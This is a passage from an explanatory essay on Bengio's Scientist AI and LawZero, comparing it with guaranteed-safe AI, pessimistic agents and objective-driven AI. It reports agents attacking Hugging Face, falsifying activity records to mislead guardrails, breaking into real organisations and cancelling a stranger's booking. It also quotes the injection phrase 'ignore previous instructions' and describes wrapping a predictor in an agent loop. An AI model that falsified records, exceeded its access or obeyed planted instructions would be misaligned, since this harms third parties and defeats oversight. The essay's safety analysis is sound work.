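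The two positions are compatible if the system calculates information gain without preferring more of it. "Moving a hive would yield 0.53 bits" is a factual answer. The Predictor should give the same number to a beekeeper who would use it to find the cause and to a pesticide maker who would use it to avoid the most revealing trial.

A rule that puts the most informative experiment first expresses a preference, and by Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, preferring one outcome to another is a goal. If the rule is a line of code in the scaffold, people can see and change the goal, as the design intends. In the 2025 proposal, however, training would build the preference for informative experiments into a neural network, the experiment generator. Its rewards would depend only on simulated results, but its suggestions would affect the world once people carried them out.

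Bengio acknowledged this to 80,000 Hours, saying that a system for choosing experiments enters "the realm of agentic systems". He would build it on top of the Predictor, with information as the user's goal and the guardrail to prevent harm. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also warned that such a system might tamper with its sources of information. They suggested ruling out tampering in the definition of the experiment, and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about. ­

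The goal becomes more worrying when the system plans several steps ahead. Suppose a laboratory has tested the dead bees for pesticide, but there is an even chance that it swapped its codes for "positive" and "negative". Neither reading the result nor asking which code the laboratory used would reveal anything about the cause on its own, but doing both could settle the question. A program that scores each step separately would give both a zero and recommend the syrup, so a good research planner has to value steps for what they make possible later.

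Buying equipment and getting access to private records are also steps of this kind. They are harmless in most research projects, but they are also the instrumental goals that make capable agents dangerous. A scaffold that ranks one experiment at a time avoids this problem but misses some of the best research plans. Having people approve each step would help if they can tell what the step is for.

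### Whether agents will be better at science

Critics of non-agentic AI argue that discovery requires much more than weighing evidence. A researcher follows up an odd result, writes a program to check it, finds that the program is wrong and tries something else, perhaps over thousands of steps. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise such sequences and rewards it for finishing. A Predictor is not trained this way, so it might answer scientific questions well but still be poor at research. If so, laboratories and companies would use agents instead, and the Predictor's safety would protect few people.

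Bengio and colleagues would leave searches and other tool use to the scaffold, under conditions set out in their 2026 paper. The scaffold may use a tool only to reduce the error on the current question, and the tool's output may enter the Predictor only as context. New documents must be contextualized first, and training must not teach the Predictor to steer the world through its tools.

An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Bengio about practical skill, noting that very knowledgeable models once struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio answered that a Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without taking those actions itself. For now, though, developers would have to retrain or fine-tune it for it to learn from new experience.

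The reply works well for looking things up, but less well for long projects. If the scaffold considers 50 options at each step and uses ten lines of argument to judge each one, a project of 1,000 steps needs at least 500,000 calls to the Predictor. An agent can propose each step directly. A network that had learned to suggest good steps would reduce the number of calls, but it would also add much of what makes a system an agent. Bengio and colleagues do not cover the design of such agents in their paper.

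The objection became much stronger in late 2026. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic's model Claude had helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, according to the mathematician Gil Kalai, OpenAI released papers that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, and solved a major problem in linear programming. Both companies build their models by imitation and reinforcement, the methods that LawZero wants to replace, and nobody has published a comparable result from a Scientist AI.

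Agents' success in mathematics may overstate how well they would do in other sciences, however. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a computer can check a candidate proof or program easily and often immediately, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Choosing carefully what to try matters much more to a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments a year than to a system that can make a million attempts, so a well-calibrated Predictor could be very valuable to the laboratory. But Zitnik doesn't expect prediction alone to be enough. In Zitnik's account, AI scientists will have to reason over days or months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, while human scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

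LawZero could also use the methods that have succeeded in mathematics. A proof's validity doesn't depend on events in the world, so a developer could train an Explainer to find proofs without rewarding it for influencing people or events. This fits the 2025 proposal, which allows optimisation in a fixed environment confined to a computer. Keeping a powerful search confined is hard, though. In July, OpenAI agents that were only trying to pass a test on a computer attacked Hugging Face.

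Bengio thinks a Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that the Predictor can check one by one. The mathematician Terence Tao has criticised current AI proofs for lacking understanding, so there is some demand for clearer reasoning. But reasoning that is easier to follow doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Nobody has published a direct test, which would give a Scientist AI and an agent of the same size the same number of laboratory experiments, say 100, and compare how many causes each identified correctly.

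## Misuse of a powerful predictor

A Predictor accurate enough to help a laboratory would also help someone who wanted to hurt people. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described two forms of misuse. A user could ask for dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon or write propaganda tailored to swing an election. A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent, deliberately or by accident.

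Honesty prevents neither kind of misuse. It makes the misuse of dangerous knowledge easier, because wrong answers hinder an attacker and the design aims to remove them. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees do not cover what bad people might do with it.

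### Turning answers into actions

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave a flat. A short program lists some possible actions and queries the Predictor about each one.

| Action | Chance that the tenant leaves | Chance that the tenant leaves unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Offer £2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Turn off the heating in January | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The program then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

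Q(goal | situation, do(*a*))

If the landlord's only goal is for the tenant to leave, the program turns off the heating. It then adds the tenant's response to the description of the situation and repeats the process. Every answer is honest, and the Predictor still has no goal or memory. The landlord supplies the goal, the program keeps the records, and the Predictor supplies the competence, which the landlord could not have programmed.

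The safe agent that Bengio wants to build would use a similar query with a safety goal added. This is the case in the last column, where the program would offer the £2,000. He would also train the agent and its guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. But anyone who controls the program can delete the safety goal from the query. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

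A well-meaning user could also get more agency than they wanted. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking for plans likely to succeed might resemble reward maximisation, and so bring back instrumental goals even though nothing in training rewarded them. If the landlord's program queries the predictor about whether the tenant will *eventually* leave, the program may favour buying up the tenant's debts, because that gives the landlord leverage later, even though the landlord never asked for it. One critic of the proposal adds that an honest answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it.

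The leading AI companies already offer agents, and these need far fewer calls to a neural network than an agent made by running the Predictor in a loop. Converting the Predictor into an agent is therefore a serious danger mainly if it understands the world better than those agents do, as Bengio hopes it will.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that access to a Scientist AI would need to be restricted and regulated. They were optimistic, however, that a public version might need only two rules: users must ask questions in factual syntax, and they must not ask about the behaviour of agents. A second instance of the system would filter out questions that broke these rules or whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

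One example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to make LSD. The rules block that wording, but a user can still ask whether a particular reaction produces a particular drug, because that is a question of chemical fact and can be phrased without mentioning a chemist.

Limiting the Predictor to probabilities also restricts its users less than it seems. Suppose a process involves six choices with ten options each. Trying every combination could take a million experiments. If the Predictor can assess each choice separately, a user needs to ask only 60 questions. An ordinary language model could suggest the options.

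The rule about agents is hard to apply without losing much of the system's value. Fornasiere and colleagues want their system to answer whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers and companies respond to it. A strict version of the rule would exclude that question and most of economics. A looser version might forbid only questions about what somebody would do in the user's place, but that would allow the landlord's questions, because they are about the consequences of an action. Even the strict version would allow a loop whose goal involved only machines or molecules.

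Most of the protection therefore has to come from the estimate of harm. It has one advantage because both instances use the same network. Much of the knowledge that makes an answer dangerous is also needed to recognise the danger. For example, a Predictor that didn't know a compound was poisonous would be of limited use to someone looking for a poison.

The second instance may lack knowledge of the user. Suppose an attack requires the answers to five questions, and 1,000 people a year ask each one for good reasons. Only one of these people, a genuine researcher, asks all five. If one attacker also asks all five, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that any single question came from the attacker. A scaffold that keeps a record for each user would estimate a 50 percent chance that someone who asks all five is the attacker. If the attacker uses five accounts, or five companies' systems, no single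 record will contain all five questions.

This is a good argument for checking who users are, even when their questions look harmless. Identity checks also let the system help people with a legitimate need. For example, a question about an overdose might be too risky to answer for an anonymous user but safe for a hospital toxicologist. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who counts as a toxicologist and keep a record of everyone's questions.

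None of these checks works if someone steals the network. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the companies providing the underlying models have far more power to prevent misuse than the businesses deploying them, because they decide who gets access to new capabilities and when. It also warns that attackers may hijack AI companies' internal agents to steal models and code.

A stolen Predictor would be more dangerous than a stolen chatbot in one respect. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief has to train the refusals out or find a way around them. A Predictor has to give an accurate probability for every question, including the questions about harm that the guardrail relies on, so its refusals exist only in the scaffold. A thief who runs the network with different code has no refusals to remove. The same is true of anyone who downloads a Predictor's published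 weights.

The design offers some protection against outsiders who try to hijack a system somebody else is using. They often hide an instruction, such as "ignore previous instructions", in a document that an AI agent will read. Bengio and colleagues point out that contextualization would turn this into a record that somebody wrote those words, which the Predictor has no reason to obey. They expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the contextualization step. Contextualization also does not stop an owner from misusing the system.

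### How much help novices get from current models

How much these safeguards matter depends on how much a lack of knowledge limits attackers. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no human help and no training beyond safety and the use of language models.

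Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

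Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. The trial therefore shows at most a modest benefit from models that are now well over a year old. It can't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

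The reasons people failed are more informative about a Predictor than the completion rates. On one task, people with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A more accurate system would remove that obstacle. It would help much less with the manual skill that laboratory work requires, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

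Accurate answers could help an attacker much more when the attack requires no manual skill. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies cyberattacks as the main current concern about people who deploy agents maliciously. An attacker can test a program immediately, and the 2026 laboratory trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help with cyberattacks.

### Who gets to ask

Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers, but it gives more power to whoever still has access. For example, suppose a financial contract pays $1 if a certain law passes and costs 50 cents. An investment fund with exclusive use of a Predictor learns that the real chance is 60 percent. If the fund finds 100 such independent opportunities and stakes a fifth of its money on each in turn, it will typically end up with about 7.5 times what it started with, provided its own trades don't move the prices.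 If everyone could query the Predictor, the contract would cost about 60 cents and the fund would have no advantage.

Wide access to a powerful predictor helps prevent its misuse in markets but makes it easier to misuse for dangerous chemistry. Regulators would therefore probably need to set different access rules for different subjects.

Predictions about people could concentrate political power as well as money. A government could ask which officials would refuse an unlawful order, or which of 1,000 messages is most likely to keep a certain voter at home. The second question applies the landlord's loop to an election. The rule against asking about agents would not prevent these questions, because it restricts members of the public and the government would own the system.

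Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now considers a dictatorship built on AI probably more likely than a loss of control, partly because he thinks he has found a technical way to avoid losing control. He fears that a small group could use AI to monitor people, shape their opinions, find opponents and develop weapons. The 2026 safety argument lists one actor concentrating resources among the harms a guardrail might check for. But the designers choose which harms it checks for, so a company or government seeking power could leave that one out.

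In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical solutions alone could not deal with misuse, and called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. Nonprofit control may help while the work is small, but the companies, governments or philanthropists who pay for a full-scale model will presumably want a say in how people use it.

He would prefer a coalition of governments to fund and control the most advanced systems. He argues that if ten governments were in charge, no single one could seize all the power, and the group would be more likely to withstand one bad member. Under the simplest treaty he proposes, countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He also wants governments to require developers to prove to independent scientists that their systems are safe. Those scientists could examine the network and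 the scaffold, but to detect misuse by the owner, they would also need a complete log of the questions put to the system.

The interviewer doubted that a coalition of governments would be safer than a company, and argued that twenty governments could work together to oppress everyone else, one of them could later take control, or their leaders could turn the system on their own citizens. Companies, by contrast, don't have armies. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies, bind its members to a clear mission and eventually admit the whole world, though he didn't guarantee that this would work. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on the founding members remaining democratic while they hold a tool that would make it easier to abandon democracy.

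Some people will ignore any treaty. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself if hostile actors turned a non-agentic AI into a dangerous one. In the same paper, they gave a strong reason not to rely on such a defender: after an attack with an engineered virus, even a superintelligent agent might have to wait months or years for a vaccine, because clinical trials and manufacturing take time.

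Countries that sign will want proof that the others are complying. Bengio thinks changes to software or chips could make verification feasible, even between the United States and China, but says too few people are working on it. Inspectors could look for the very large computing facilities needed to train a Predictor. The promise not to dominate others would be much harder to verify, because asking a Predictor about a rival country's voters takes no more computing power than asking it about the weather.

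## Comparison with guaranteed-safe AI and other world-model programmes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. Much of the programme's appeal is that inspectors who distrust a developer can still check a mathematical proof. Bengio is one of the paper's 17 authors, and the paper describes his early work on Scientist AI as an example of the approach.

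Developers of a guaranteed-safe system must prove or quantify how safe it is. To do this, they need a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then shows that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

Suppose an AI system designs the controller for a hospital pump that gives a patient painkiller at the press of a button. In the world model, each dose raises the concentration in the blood by 2 units, and the concentration halves every hour. Under the specification, the concentration must never exceed 5 units. The AI proposes a controller that blocks any dose within an hour of the last one. The proof that this controller meets the specification is short, because the concentration just after a dose can never exceed 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 units.

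This proof covers every possible pattern of button presses, so no one has to predict when the patient will press the button. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour that nobody can model accurately in the same way. The proof also holds whether or not the AI that designed the controller has goals of its own. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people need to trust only the checker, the model and the specification.

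### Where probabilities replace proof

A Scientist AI fills the same three roles with learned components. Its world model is the posterior over causal theories, its specification is a description of harm in ordinary language, and its verifier is the scaffold, which compares the Predictor's estimate of harm with a threshold.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each role by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They put Bengio's learned distribution over theories at level 2 of 5 for world models, above a black-box simulator and below a model that human experts have fully audited. People can test a level 2 model by checking whether it gives enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. The 2026 design seems closer to level 1, because its theories are no longer explicit.

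The verifier falls further short because its estimates become exact only with unlimited computation. That puts it at level 6 of 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. At level 8, the developer can stop after a finite time and know how much the verifier has left to cover. The June 2026 theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor, but nobody can calculate the quantities in the bound.

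Probabilities have an advantage when the world model leaves something out. Suppose 3 percent of patients clear the painkiller slowly and still have 80 percent of it in their blood after an hour. If they press the button every hour, their concentration will climb towards 10 units, twice the limit. The proof is still valid for the patients the world model describes, but it doesn't cover these patients. A Predictor trained on medical records might estimate a 3 percent chance that a patient who keeps pressing will exceed the limit, and a guardrail could then reject the controller. However, nobody could prove that the 3 percent estimate was correct.

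### Is the world too complicated to model?

The most common objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that nobody can build a faithful model of the world, and the slow patients illustrate this. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions and a match between the formal description and the deployed system. Any of these can be wrong while the proof remains correct.

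Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the pump's model allowed for patients who clear the drug slowly, the verifier would require about 2.3 hours between doses instead of one. The longer interval would protect everyone, but most patients would get less pain relief than they could safely have.

Another way to include uncertainty is to allow for the chance that the model fails. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for the model holds in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of 1 in 100,000, this guaranteed minimum is 98.6 percent for a day but only 0.5 percent for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready.

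Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every way a plan might do harm. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

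One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that its world model may be wrong. Its proponents' best reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model lets other people see and challenge those beliefs. This favours guaranteed-safe AI over Scientist AI, whose beliefs are mostly hidden in the Predictor's weights. Scientist AI avoids the labour of writing a model and can learn about people and institutions, but its theories may all be wrong too.

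### Is any specification complete?

A pump that never gives any painkiller would satisfy the specification. Adding a minimum dose would close that gap, but nobody knows how to write down everything that matters for a general-purpose assistant. A measure that normally tracks harm may also stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications that demand more than safety requires, and specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of each part. For a self-driving car, for example, a collision is much easier to define than the correct interpretation of every camera image. They also want specifications that a system can fully meet, so that there is then nothing further to optimise. They add that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do.

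This problem is milder for Scientist AI, whose designers don't have to translate "harm" into logic but can still leave a harm out.

Both objections are weakest for narrow systems. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, which almost never leaves its rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. A safety case for software can be even easier to make, because a program's code largely determines what it does. Guaranteed-safe AI has made most of its practical progress there.

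### ARIA changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to turn guaranteed-safe AI into working technology. Its programme, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched it. He originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

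That plan changed within two years. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had cancelled its machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. The strand would have paid a dedicated team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought ARIA would probably have selected no team.

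ARIA moved the £18 million for that strand into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main application. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

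ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has reported few results so far. The result it describes in most detail comes from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply processes and is now working with companies on products. This is useful groundwork, but it is still far from running a powerful AI system behind a gatekeeper.

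The move towards software looks sensible. Ammann points to an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI is greatly reducing the work they require. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

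Scientist AI's scaffold is ordinary code, so a developer could try to prove that no answer leaves the system without passing the guardrail. Such a proof would remove one way for the design to fail, though it wouldn't show that the guardrail's estimates were right.

### Keeping the agent but limiting it

Before Michael Cohen worked with Bengio on the 2024 harm bounds and the 2025 proposal, he and Marcus Hutter wrote *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an agent that still pursues goals but plans for the worst case. The agent ranks its theories of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward under those theories.

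Suppose such an agent controls the pump, and its three leading theories about a patient have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.07. Raising the dose would earn a reward of 10 under the first two and −50 under the third, while leaving it alone would earn 3 under all three. An agent that averaged over these theories would raise the dose, for an expected reward of about 5.7. The pessimistic agent needs all three theories to reach 95 percent, so it leaves the dose alone.

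An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a nurse. When the agent has reason to think the mentor might do better than the agent's own worst-case estimate for itself, it can hand over the decision and learn from what happens. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any given kind of event that has never happened before. They also proved that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often.

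In a 2021 paper with Neel Nanda, they applied the same caution to an AI that imitates a person. Suppose the nurse would raise the dose with probability 0.9 under one plausible theory and 0.6 under another. The imitator uses the lower estimate for each action, so it raises the dose 60 percent of the time, leaves it alone 10 percent of the time and asks the nurse the remaining 30 percent.

Both guarantees assume that the correct theory is among the candidates, and the algorithms are idealisations that nobody could run on a realistic problem. Avoiding unprecedented events is also an awkward rule for science, because discoveries are often unprecedented. But the rule doesn't require anyone to list the disasters in advance, as a formal specification and Bengio's guardrail both do.

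Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is more optimistic than him about agents. His design, which he calls *objective-driven AI*, plans with a learned world model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. LeCun explained to James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that a user can specify a target state and let the system search for a sequence of actions that leads to it.

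LeCun's model learns a simplified representation that leaves out details it cannot predict, much as the gas law relates pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules. This makes planning practical, but a detail that is hard to predict may be the one that matters for safety. For example, a representation that captures how most patients respond to a painkiller might leave out the few whose bodies clear the drug slowly.

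Safety is supposed to come from built-in objectives that the system cannot change. In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed a hard-wired cost that learning never alters, and he has since described guardrail objectives that every plan must satisfy. If harm only adds to a plan's cost, a planner that minimises total cost may still choose a harmful plan. For example, it would choose a harmful plan with a task cost of 2 and a harm penalty of 5 over a safe plan with a task cost of 10. A strict limit would rule out the harmful plan, but only if the world model predicted the harm.

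The three designs respond differently to uncertainty. LeCun told Manyika that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action and correct its model, as infants do when they drop toys from a high chair. Cohen's agent would avoid the action or ask its mentor. A Predictor would report its uncertainty and leave the decision to the scaffold. LeCun's approach is probably the fastest way to learn, but it's a poor choice when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

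It is also the approach with the most working technology. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on under 62 hours of robot data, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects. Its planner chose actions to match an image of the goal and had no separate objective for avoiding harm.

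| Design | Does it have goals? | World model | Guarantee and main assumptions | Built by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | It may, since the verifier checks what it does | Explicit mathematical model, which can include uncertainty | A proof or bound on harm, if the model and specification are right | Verified software and tools in development, but no general-purpose system |
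| Scientist AI | Not in the Predictor | Posterior over causal theories, stored in a neural network | A low chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, if such Predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them | Experiments on parts of the design |
| Pessimistic agent | Yes, it maximises worst-case reward | The most probable theories | Probably no unprecedented event of a given kind, if the correct theory is a candidate and the agent is pessimistic enough | Idealised algorithms with proofs |
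| Objective-driven AI | Yes, within built-in limits | Neural network that predicts simplified states | No formal guarantee; safety depends on accurate predictions and adequate limits | Robot planning, without the safety objectives |

### Checks outside the model

In September 2026, Bengio and Qinghua Lu argued in *AI Safety* that even a trustworthy Predictor would not be enough, and that it should be one of several partly independent checks across the whole system. In one of their examples, an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. It couldn't restore the booking afterwards. A Predictor might have warned against this, but a simple ownership check in the booking system would have prevented it without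 any forecast.

Accurate forecasting also depends on accurate information. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told some of its agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. A Predictor would have treated the statement about internet access as a claim that might be false, but it could reasonably have thought the claim very likely to be true and underestimated the risk. Testing the connection would have revealed the error.

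An agent may also falsify the information a guardrail relies on. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record would evaluate the wrong command.

Lu and Bengio would use the Predictor alongside conventional software checks, independent verifiers and direct measurements of the environment. The *harness*, the software that controls an agent's tools and permissions, would use all of these to allow an action, restrict it, refer it to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, and report to people by a route the agent couldn't reach. Checks that don't depend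 on the Predictor or its sources are the most valuable, because a second neural network reading the same falsified record would probably make the same mistake.

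## LawZero and the roles proposed for Scientist AI

Whether a Predictor ever joins these checks depends mostly on LawZero. In spring 2024, Bengio began the work that led to LawZero, and he launched it in June 2025. Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, incubated LawZero, which still works from Mila's headquarters. Bengio is scientific director and shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who used to run a building management startup. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that Ramadori hoped for 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

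In January, LawZero (2026) announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, was the first to join a separate advisory council. Bengio told Fortune that LawZero needs more than a technical solution because even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". The board is supposed to protect the mission, but its stated priorities for the first year were fundraising, computing and international growth.

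LawZero's team page also lists the founder of METR and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Both organisations test AI companies' models. Advice from these two people should help LawZero test its own system, but it would also make an evaluation by either organisation less independent.

### Money and output

Philanthropists funded LawZero's first year. The Gates Foundation's grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms, according to LawZero (2025). The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* gives the total raised by then. Governments have since promised far more. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation between the two countries, seven months before they announced their funding.

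| Date | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Philanthropic donors | About US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed sum, bringing the total above US$35 million |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Computing resources |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

LawZero (2026) describes the September commitment as "up to" C$300 million, so the final sum may be lower. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

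The leading AI companies have far more money than LawZero. Bengio puts the Canadian and German commitment at more than US$200 million, while Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, described LawZero's competitors as organisations with $100 billion. Bengio agreed that hundreds of millions would be "peanuts" compared with what those companies have, but thought it would be enough for a proof of concept.

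LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures don't compromise safety. That independence will be harder to maintain now that two governments are its largest funders and it hopes to sell products. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has presented the funding as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms".

So far, LawZero's researchers have published the 2025 proposal, the overview for general readers, the formal safety argument and the experiment on detecting dropout, but they have not released a Predictor, a contextualized dataset or a guardrail. The first product, due for demonstration in 2027, is supposed to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the organization might also work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build its methods into their models. Eventually, LawZero might offer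 its own alternative to ChatGPT.

No other organisation appears to be building the same design. The formal safety argument has 16 authors, including four who work at the research firm Arb and others at universities, but LawZero leads the project. If LawZero failed or changed direction, there would be no second team to continue the work.

### Replacing agents

A working Scientist AI could replace agents, guard agents that others build, or do research while governments pause more dangerous development. In its original, non-agentic form, it could replace agents only if the law restricted agents or customers preferred a system that doesn't act. Customers probably won't prefer one, since they want AI to do work for them. Bengio told Fortune that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

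His plan to build a safe agent on top of the Predictor makes replacement more plausible. Companies could then offer customers an agent, provided it performed about as well as existing ones at a similar price. But someone would first have to spend billions of dollars on an untested training method.

Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing if the method might produce more capable AI. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. LawZero has since published the mathematics, so the main remaining explanation is competition, though the companies may also doubt that the method will work.

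Wiblin suggested that a company that was already losing might be more willing to bet on Scientist AI. Suppose a leading company has a 50 percent chance of dominating the market, and the bet would raise this to 70 percent if the method worked and lower it to 40 percent if it didn't. The bet improves the company's chances only if the method is more than 33 percent likely to work. If a trailing company has a 5 percent chance, which would rise to 30 percent if the method worked and fall to 4 percent if it didn't, the method needs to be only about 4 percent likely to work. Bengio found the idea plausible, but he is more interested in countries. In the summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), 80,000 Hours names Canada, the UK, the EU and Australia as powers that might overtake the leading companies by specialising in safety.

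Rules could also force companies to switch. Bengio argues that governments are reluctant to regulate because they fear helping foreign rivals, and that a demonstrably safe way to build capable AI would make regulation much easier. But companies may not pay for a large demonstration until rules require safer AI, and governments may not pass those rules until they have seen the demonstration. LawZero is trying to avoid this deadlock with small-scale experiments, an approach that depends largely on whether people find results from small models convincing.

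Many safety researchers would rather improve existing methods. Wiblin presented their argument that if fixing the worst practices cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, that would be worth four times as much as a new method that cut it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that the world should do both, since his research costs a fraction of what companies spend and even a 1 percent risk is unacceptable to him.

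That answers the concern about money well, but it is less convincing about staff. In his October letter, Bengio urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies, and said that LawZero and groups like it lack time and staff. Some of the people he wants to recruit are now trying to fix the existing systems. If they left, LawZero might also lose the insiders most likely to persuade those companies to install its guardrail.

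### Guarding agents that others build

A guardrail needs much less money than a full replacement, but it protects people only from the agents that use it. Suppose all agents are equally dangerous, 80 percent of them have the guardrail, and it stops 99 percent of their harmful actions. About 21 percent of all harmful actions would still get through, nearly all from unguarded agents. Improving the guardrail to 99.9 percent would only reduce this to about 20 percent, but extending it to 95 percent of agents would reduce it to about 6 percent.

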